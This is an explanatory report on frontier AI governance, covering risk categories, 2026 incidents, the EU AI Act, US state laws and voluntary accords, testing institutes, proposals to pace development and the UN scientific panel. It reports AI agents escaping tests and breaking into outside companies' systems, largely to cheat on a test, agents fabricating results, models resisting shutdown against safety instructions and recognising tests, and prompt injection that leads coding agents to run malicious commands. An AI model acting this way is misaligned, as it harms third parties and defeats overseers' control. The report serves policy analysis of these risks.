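# International governance of frontier AI: proposed bodies, verification, and whether damage to democracy raises long-term risk

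## Why frontier AI may need public institutions, and where democracy comes in

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can draft a contract, write software, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer by itself, whereas a narrow system might only play chess or read X-rays. The international governance of frontier AI covers the laws, agencies and agreements that states use to try to manage the dangers of these systems across borders. Much of it exists only as proposals. Governments met to discuss these dangers at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and commissioned a shared scientific assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*.

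In the second edition of that assessment, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The money buys data, specialised labour and compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI), and few organisations can afford it. The best-known developers are American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba close behind.

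Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm as severe as mass death or lasting loss of human control, whether from misuse, accident or AI acting against human intentions. Writers usually divide it into misuse, loss of control and power concentration.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do great harm, such as by making a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody knows how much material obstacles, such as obtaining ingredients and equipment, still hinder novices.

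Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to cause this but were improving in relevant areas. They also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so tests may miss dangerous abilities.

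Power concentration means that control over AI, and through it over the economy or the state, passes to very few people. This can happen even if the AI does exactly what its owners want. The case for worrying about it rests mostly on reasoning. A ruler or company that can replace officials, analysts and soldiers with obedient machines no longer needs those people's cooperation, which removes a check on its power.

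### The incidents of 2026

The evidence on loss of control changed in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human oversight) got out of a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed them to do so, and they were largely trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

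The timing matters as much for governance as the break-in does, because Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were behind it. One OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, and the company connected the two events a day later. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", did stop the agents and quarantine the main model, so this was not a full loss of control.

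On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three other incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It later found a fourth, from January. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) also notes a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. Staff there had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online. In September, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies during testing.

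METR, a research organisation that studies AI agents, has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents escaped from tests, made up results or did things their users had not wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. None came close to causing a catastrophe. That leaves lawmakers with serious failures in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk, an awkward middle category that *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) identified in August.

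### The case for public institutions

A country can regulate its own developers well and still be harmed by a model trained elsewhere. People use AI products across borders, and the effects of accidents and attacks cross borders too. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho and colleagues (2023) infer that a country's rules may fail to manage the risks even within its own borders. The number of possible sources of harm also tends to grow. They cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so many others may later be able to build what only a few firms can build today.

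Competition discourages caution because a company that spends an extra six months on safety tests may lose customers to one that does not, and a government that requires the tests may fear losing ground to a rival state. US House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the United States would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The heads of several rival companies had just called for slower development, but Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. A rule that in practice binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of going first.

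Developers also have reasons to keep important information to themselves, and outsiders mostly learn what developers choose to publish. In late July, Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI companies, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about breaches during its tests. Irregular regards the breaches as a single issue, but the four companies disclosed them separately, with Google last (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

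Candid disclosure can also mislead. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It withdrew that reading in September after a longer investigation, and now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It had also searched about 481 million records of model activity for further cases and found none as serious. No outsider could have run that search or made that correction without the company's consent.

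METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and the training data. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate, initially for eight weeks. But companies can limit investigations that depend on their consent. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared the inquiry at OpenAI to an air-crash investigation whose scope the aircraft manufacturer had restricted. Fortune (2026) concluded that a regulator needs the power to compel companies to hand over evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify at a September 30 US Senate subcommittee hearing on such incidents, according to the subcommittee's chairman in Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

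The 2026 incidents support this argument about information better than the other two. But a single national government could create an investigator with legal powers, like those that investigate air crashes. The case for an *international* body therefore has to rest on cross-border harms and competition between states.

### The case against

Governments can regulate AI too early. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI abilities change quickly but evidence of harm arrives slowly, so acting at once may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. This concern applies most to detailed technical standards, which go out of date as AI systems change. It applies much less to a duty to report incidents, because the reports would supply the missing evidence. A related objection is that other AI risks are more urgent than existential ones. A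 2025 Brookings commentary, published before the incidents, urged policymakers to spend most of their effort on the more urgent risks while still learning to understand the existential ones.

Another danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Frontier AI is prone to this because a handful of firms hold much of the expertise a regulator would need, and they can absorb the cost of audits and licences that might put a small competitor out of business. In its literature review *International AI Institutions*, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, observes that the idea of new international bodies has gained support among many of the industry's leading actors. Their support may be sincere, but firms that hoped to help write the rules would also express it. Still, without a regulator, the companies are left to regulate themselves, which Johnson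 argued they can do.

Regulation may also deprive people of the benefits of AI in medicine, research and education, and people with the fewest resources could be hurt most. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are especially useful to researchers and companies with small budgets. But they cannot be recalled after release, which makes them an obvious target for strict rules.

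Some critics would rather rely on the courts. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the September hearing, argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Liability may be enough to compensate a hacked company, but it works poorly for catastrophes, because the damage could exceed what any company could pay and few people might survive to sue.

The hardest objection is about enforcement. The financier George Soros argues in Project Syndicate's *The AI Apocalypse?* that, because the incentives to cheat are strong, AI rules would have to apply and be enforceable worldwide, which he considers "unattainable". Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with the technology. Ho and colleagues concede that adequate monitoring between rival great powers would be very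 difficult, though they think a shared interest in safety might make some of it possible.

### How much detection does restraint need?

Soros's objection depends on how often cheating would be caught, which a simple example from game theory can make more precise. Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing ahead with dangerous AI development. The numbers represent how well each state does, with State A's result first.

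| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If neither state can see what the other is doing, each does better by racing. A state that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and end up with 1, although both would prefer 3.

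Now let the states agree on restraint, and let *p* be the chance that one detects the other's cheating in time to respond. A detected cheat faces a race and gets 1. An undetected cheat gets 4. On average, then, cheating pays 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, while restraint pays 3. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

3 ≥ 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, which simplifies to *p* ≥ 1/3.

The threat behind the agreement is credible because a state that discovers its rival is racing does better by racing too. With these payoffs, an agreement can hold even if most cheating would go undetected, since the required chance of detection is only one third.

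The required chance of detection depends heavily on the payoffs. If a lone racer expected lasting dominance, worth 10 instead of 4, the required chance would rise to 7/9, or about 78%. False alarms also raise it. In the original example, a 10% risk that a mistaken accusation sets off a race lowers the value of restraint to 2.8 and raises the required chance of detection to 40%.

The example also leaves out that there are more than two states and that the companies inside them have their own aims. Governments do not know the payoffs and may disagree about them, particularly about whether a race risks disaster for everyone, including bystanders. A state that cheats may gain a decisive lead before it is detected. The example also doesn't show how an agreement would begin, since a state that expects its rival to race will still race.

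### What an international body can do

Ho and colleagues list eight functions for international governance and group them into four possible institutions. The Institute for Law & AI sorts 49 proposals into seven models. The two schemes overlap heavily, and most of their content fits under seven headings.

| Function | What the body does | Existing institution with a similar task |
|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence | Brings experts together to establish what science can say about abilities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
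| Set standards | Writes common safety rules | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Coordinate regulators | Aligns national rules so that they do not clash or leave gaps | G7 group of large economies |
| Verify | Checks that parties keep an agreement | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Enforce | Attaches consequences to breaches, or restricts inputs such as chips | Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering |
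| Do joint research | Pools scientists, compute and models for work on safety | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| Share benefits | Gives countries without an AI industry access to systems and skills | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

The institute's review also includes emergency response, a function that looks less remote after July 2026.

Each task has its own difficulty. A scientific panel on AI would lack the almost two decades of international assessments that preceded the climate panel. A body that sets standards must keep pace with the technology and give states a reason to join. A joint safety laboratory might not get access to the best models, and might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build them. Sharing benefits is hard because a system that helps design medicines can also help design poisons.

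However, some functions can support others. Ho and colleagues tentatively suggest that access to advanced AI could reward states for accepting oversight. In the two-state example, if a shared benefit raised the value of restraint from 3 to 3.5, the necessary chance of detection would fall from one third to one sixth.

States can do this work without creating a new organisation. They can regulate at home and let the effects spread abroad through trade, apply existing international law, or widen an existing agency's mandate. The Institute for Law & AI's reviewers acknowledge that governments have lately tended to extend what they already have, and that the United States has moved towards non-binding agreements instead of treaties.

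### Where democracy comes in

These institutions, whatever their form, depend on governments that can pay for them, pass laws and make companies comply. In a democracy, a government's ability to do this depends on citizens. Democratic harm is damage to citizens' ability to form judgements and act on them through accountable institutions. Large numbers of convincing fabrications could cause such harm, as could a leader who used AI to govern without officials or courts that might refuse an order.

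Response capacity is a society's ability to notice a serious danger, agree on action and carry it out. Noticing a danger does not guarantee the right response. At OpenAI, one team saw a warning sign in May, but others still did not respond correctly in July.

The claim linking the two ideas is that the harm AI does to democracy now will leave societies less able to respond to danger later. People who cannot agree on facts or trust their institutions would be slower to recognise a danger and less willing to accept burdensome measures against it. If this is right, damage to democracy raises the risk of catastrophe even when it does not directly cause one.

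## National regulators and testing institutes

Governments can regulate companies that sell AI on their territory without a world body. By early December 2026 the European Union had a law covering the most capable models and a regulator able to enforce it. The United States had no federal equivalent. It had one state law in force, another due to take effect in January, and promises that six companies had made at the White House.

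### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other developers can build into their own products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission (the EU's executive) counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and it can produce text, speech, images or video.

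The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A common estimate of training compute allows six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

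6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is just below the line. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does.

Developers can estimate compute before training starts, which makes it a practical trigger, but it is a poor long-term measure of danger. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall every two years in the compute needed to match a given model. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could match a 2024 model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with only 2 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would not apply to the new model.

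Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These risks include loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

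A voluntary code of practice gives companies a standard way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it, so it has to demonstrate compliance some other way.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model for testing and require a company to reduce risks. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below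 €500 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has also postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or later, but this does not affect general-purpose models.

The AI Office calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as September 1 and puts the number of recipients at more than 30. The questions covered safety, security and copyright. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "even recall AI models"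 (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen thought it was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of whether the Act keeps the regulator informed. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the Act. But according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. A duty to report does little when a company does not know what its models have done, and OpenAI did not know until July 20. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, also describes criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement.

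### State laws and federal promises in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes the commitments in a company's framework enforceable. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

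Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an agent broke into another company's computers, its developer could therefore plausibly argue that it did not have to report the incident.

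New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Its penalties are $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee frontier developers.

The Trump administration wants to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. The White House then proposed legislation that would override these laws without creating a new regulator. In July 2026, AGORA's database of AI policies listed the proposal as not enacted (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). The issue later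 became part of the fight over AI in the November elections.

In place of federal regulation, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which includes xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have independent board members oversee everyone involved. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

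It also had no dates until December 3, when the companies accepted a timetable. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also choose their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Financial auditing has the same conflict, but the law sets standards for financial auditors and punishes those who ignore them.

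Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also told companies in October to report incidents. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that the trigger was an Anthropic incident in which a model under test submitted visa applications. Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed going further, with a permanent AI Safety Board and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

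| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Enforcer | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Binding and in force | AI Office | 3% of global turnover or €15 million; recall |
| California's SB 53 | Binding and in force | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 1, 2027 | State attorney general | $3 million for repeat violations |
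| White House Accord | Voluntary | None | None |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Not enacted | Proposed AI Safety Board | $250,000 per violation per day |

### How testing institutes get access to models

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. The United Kingdom set up the first in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. The American institute has become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

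Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model. Companies grant access through voluntary agreements, typically to a version close to release. Testers may also get a version with some safeguards removed, so they can see what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. They report their findings to the company, which decides how to respond. Companies have reasons to cooperate, since governments have classified knowledge about weapons that private testers lack. But an institute that depends on goodwill has to consider whether it will lose access to the next model if it publishes a harsh report.

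In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CGTN (2026) reported that, according to officials, the partnerships built on Biden-era agreements that the Trump administration had renegotiated. An executive order in June then created a 30-day window in which companies can let security agencies examine models before release. Companies can decline, and the government gains no power to stop a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The AI Office, by contrast, has the right to demand access, although it prefers to ask.

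The institutes also work together through an international network launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety" and describes what the network's joint exercises have covered.

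In the first exercise, in 2024, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, answers in several languages and its tendency to make things up when summarising text. They found that seemingly small differences in method could change the results. This is a serious problem for any international rule based on what a model can do, because two governments could test the same model in good faith and disagree about whether it had exceeded the rule's limit.

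Singapore led a second exercise, which tested safeguards in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Nine members took part, and the United States was not among those listed. The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about matters such as violent crime and privacy, some of them designed to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. People and an AI model then graded the answers. Protection varied by language and by type of harm, and the AI grader was more reliable in some cases than in others. A model that passes a safety test in English may therefore behave worse in another language, and an automated test may miss the problem.

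A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. It used open and closed models, and the participants cared more about how to run such tests than about the scores. All three exercises were useful groundwork, but testing an open-weight model together shows little about whether a company would let ten governments examine an unreleased system, because anyone can download an open-weight model.

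### Proposals to slow development

Testing shows what a model can do after a company has trained it, but some people in the industry want limits on how quickly companies build the next one. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI abilities. According to Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement*, the main dispute is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI, known as recursive self-improvement.

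Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had alarmed him. The incident did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

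His plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help, because some coordination between competitors raises legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday.

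Voluntary action was not enough, Amodei argued on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
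- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help to build its successors.
- The law would moderate the rate at which AI abilities advance across the industry.

The wait might last 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). This could limit how much AI speeds up its own development. Suppose that a company takes 180 days to build a new model and that each model cuts the time needed for the next by a fifth. The following models take 144, 115 and 92 days, and so on. The total never exceeds 900 days (180 ÷ 0.2), so on paper the company could build an unlimited number of models in under two and a half years. Real development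 would hit other limits first, such as the time needed for experiments and new chips. But if each model must wait 60 days before it can help build the next, there can be no more than about six generations a year, or about four with a 90-day wait.

Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, which gives staff time to examine a new model before that model starts work on the next. The wait still allows 26 generations a year, so it would hardly constrain development. The company also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Stanton reports that Amodei wants legislation because a single company that doesn't take the same precautions could endanger everyone, however careful the others are. He still rejects a full pause, which he considers infeasible and likely to let authoritarian states build the technology first.

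David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" because its costs are fixed. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million. The suspicion has some history. Scientific American reported that an earlier Anthropic call for a pause came days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics read such warnings as business strategy.

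The objection is strongest against rules that apply to everyone. California largely avoids it by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, which few start-ups can afford to train. But safety advocates reply to Sacks that exempting small developers is risky because small models can be dangerous too, particularly ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Legislators cannot fully satisfy both sides, but it would help if someone other than the companies wrote the detailed requirements.

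### What national rules reach across borders

National rules spread mainly through access to markets. The AI Act applies to a company in California or Hangzhou if it offers its models in the EU. Some of the benefit reaches people outside the EU, because a company that tests a model thoroughly and protects it from theft has done so for all its users. Other duties spread less, because a company can, for example, label AI-generated images in Europe and leave them unlabelled elsewhere.

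A regulator's leverage over companies depends on how much they earn in its market. A company that earns 20% of its revenue in the EU would lose far more by leaving than by paying a fine of 3% of its revenue, but one that earns only 1% there might prefer to leave. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld its new multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. An order to withdraw a model from the European market also has limited reach, since it doesn't stop anyone from running the model in the United States.

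Rules based on sales also miss models that companies keep for themselves. The Commission's guidance applies the AI Act's duties throughout development if a company intends to sell the model. But the Act largely leaves out models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. California goes a little further by requiring its largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, although the state cannot block that use.

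This gap may cover some of the most dangerous systems. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Withholding such a model prevents customers from misusing it, but the model could still escape or help to build a stronger one. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began inside a company's own test. Amodei's proposed power to block internal use would address these risks, but no regulator in the EU or the United States has that power over a model that a company never intends to sell.

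A company that moved abroad would still be subject to the AI Act as long as it kept selling in Europe. Developers that do not need Western customers are harder to regulate. A Chinese company can choose to sell only in China, and if it publishes a model's weights, people elsewhere can download them whether or not a regulator approves. Governments can build models too, and the AI Act excludes systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. To address foreign developers, some proposals would have an international body certify each country's regulator and would restrict trade with countries that fail certification.

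## The United Nations scientific panel and Global Dialogue

Since 2025, the United Nations has created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss what to do about it. The United Nations cannot certify a country's AI regulator or order a company to withdraw a model, and neither new body can make binding decisions. The Security Council, which can, also discussed AI in November 2026.

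### How the General Assembly created them

Both bodies go back to the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology that UN member states adopted in September 2024. After intergovernmental negotiations (Onmanorama, 2026), the General Assembly created both the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote.

The panel met open opposition six months later, when the Assembly voted on its membership. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, but Russia, China and many American allies voted in favour.

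The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists 40 members from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. The co-chairs they elected are Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

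The panel's mandate forbids work on military AI, which the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, handles separately. That committee approved one resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5 and another on AI in nuclear command systems by 115 to 8, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This division leaves a gap in the study of catastrophic risk, because the panel can study whether AI would help a terrorist make a pathogen but regards military chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate.

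The panel also cannot tell governments what to do. At the United Nations briefing that launched the report, a journalist asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role and would politicise its work.

The panel also has limited access to evidence. Its job is to synthesise existing research, so it does not test models, and it cannot make companies hand over data.

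### What the panel found

The report came out on July 1, 2026. Its section on AI capabilities relies heavily on benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level scientific reasoning, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%.

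The panel also used METR's estimates of the length of software tasks that agents can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. That length has doubled about every 4.6 months since October 2024. At this rate it grows about sixfold in a year (2^(12/4.6) ≈ 6.1), so an annual report on AI will be well out of date before the next one appears. Ressa acknowledged at the launch that the panel's figures stopped in May and already felt old.

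The panel concluded that scientists cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. It cited laboratory experiments in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Safety tests give limited reassurance because models can sometimes recognise them, and because AI companies design most of the tests and choose most of the results that governments see.

The members considered agents a "governance step change", because existing institutions assume that a person is closely involved in what the software does. They doubted that adding a human reviewer at every step would automatically help, and suggested that people focus on uncertain decisions, ethical judgements and work that machines cannot yet check. They also warned that testing one agent at a time will miss dangers that arise when several interact, such as collusion. Attackers can also manipulate agents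 by hiding instructions in the documents and code they read. In one set of experiments, this method got coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

Two weeks after the launch, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had seen early signs while the panel was still working, but the panel, which relied on published research, had no way of knowing about them.

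The findings on information and democracy focus on three harms. Epistemic erosion is a gradual decline in people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood. The "liar's dividend" is the advantage dishonest people gain once everyone knows about deepfakes (convincing fabricated images, video or audio), because they can dismiss real evidence as fake. Synthetic consensus is AI-generated content that makes an opinion look far more popular than it is.

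The evidence for these harms is patchier than the definitions. Researchers counted 82 deepfakes of public figures across 38 countries in the year to July 2024, or about two per country. The panel wrote that deepfakes had heavily influenced some elections, but elsewhere in the same report it acknowledged that experts dispute how far AI was involved in its leading examples. The case it treated as most consequential, Romania's annulled presidential election, largely concerned how a platform had promoted a candidate's content. The panel also said it remains poorly understood how individual conversations with AI could lead to society-wide effects, including epistemic erosion. It therefore offers a plausible mechanism by which democratic harm weakens response capacity, but no measure of how large the effect is.

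Its evidence on concentration is firmer. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of that year's notable models.

### Consensus in six weeks

Ressa described the report as "the minimum we all agree on", which suggests that any member could have kept a finding out. But the report's formal rule required only "broad consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. The members published no votes or dissenting opinions, so readers cannot tell which findings were hard to agree on.

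They were more open about disagreements among other experts. Forecasts of AI's contribution to productivity range from less than 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. In one large survey of forecasters, most of the disagreement persisted among people who assumed the same rate of AI progress, because they differed over how the economy would absorb it.

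The members wrote the report in about a month and a half, and some errors reflect the haste. The summary puts the share of new jobs at more than 60% "in 2018 compared to 1945", whereas the chapter on economics gives roughly 60%, starts from 1940 and refers only to the United States. To support a statement that well-designed AI tools help pupils, the report cites a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children laptops. These errors do not affect the findings on control, but years of outside review would probably have caught them.

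The United States objected to the UN having this role at all, and parts of the report make that objection easier to argue. The panel assumes that the UN is the foremost global forum for cross-border risks of this size. It calls a UN platform a "promising option" for talks between developers and governments, and suggests that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres may help. These remarks are mild, but they come close to recommendations, which the panel is not supposed to make, and they favour the organisation that appointed it. UN officials also run the panel's secretariat, although the people who help with drafting answer to the panel on content.

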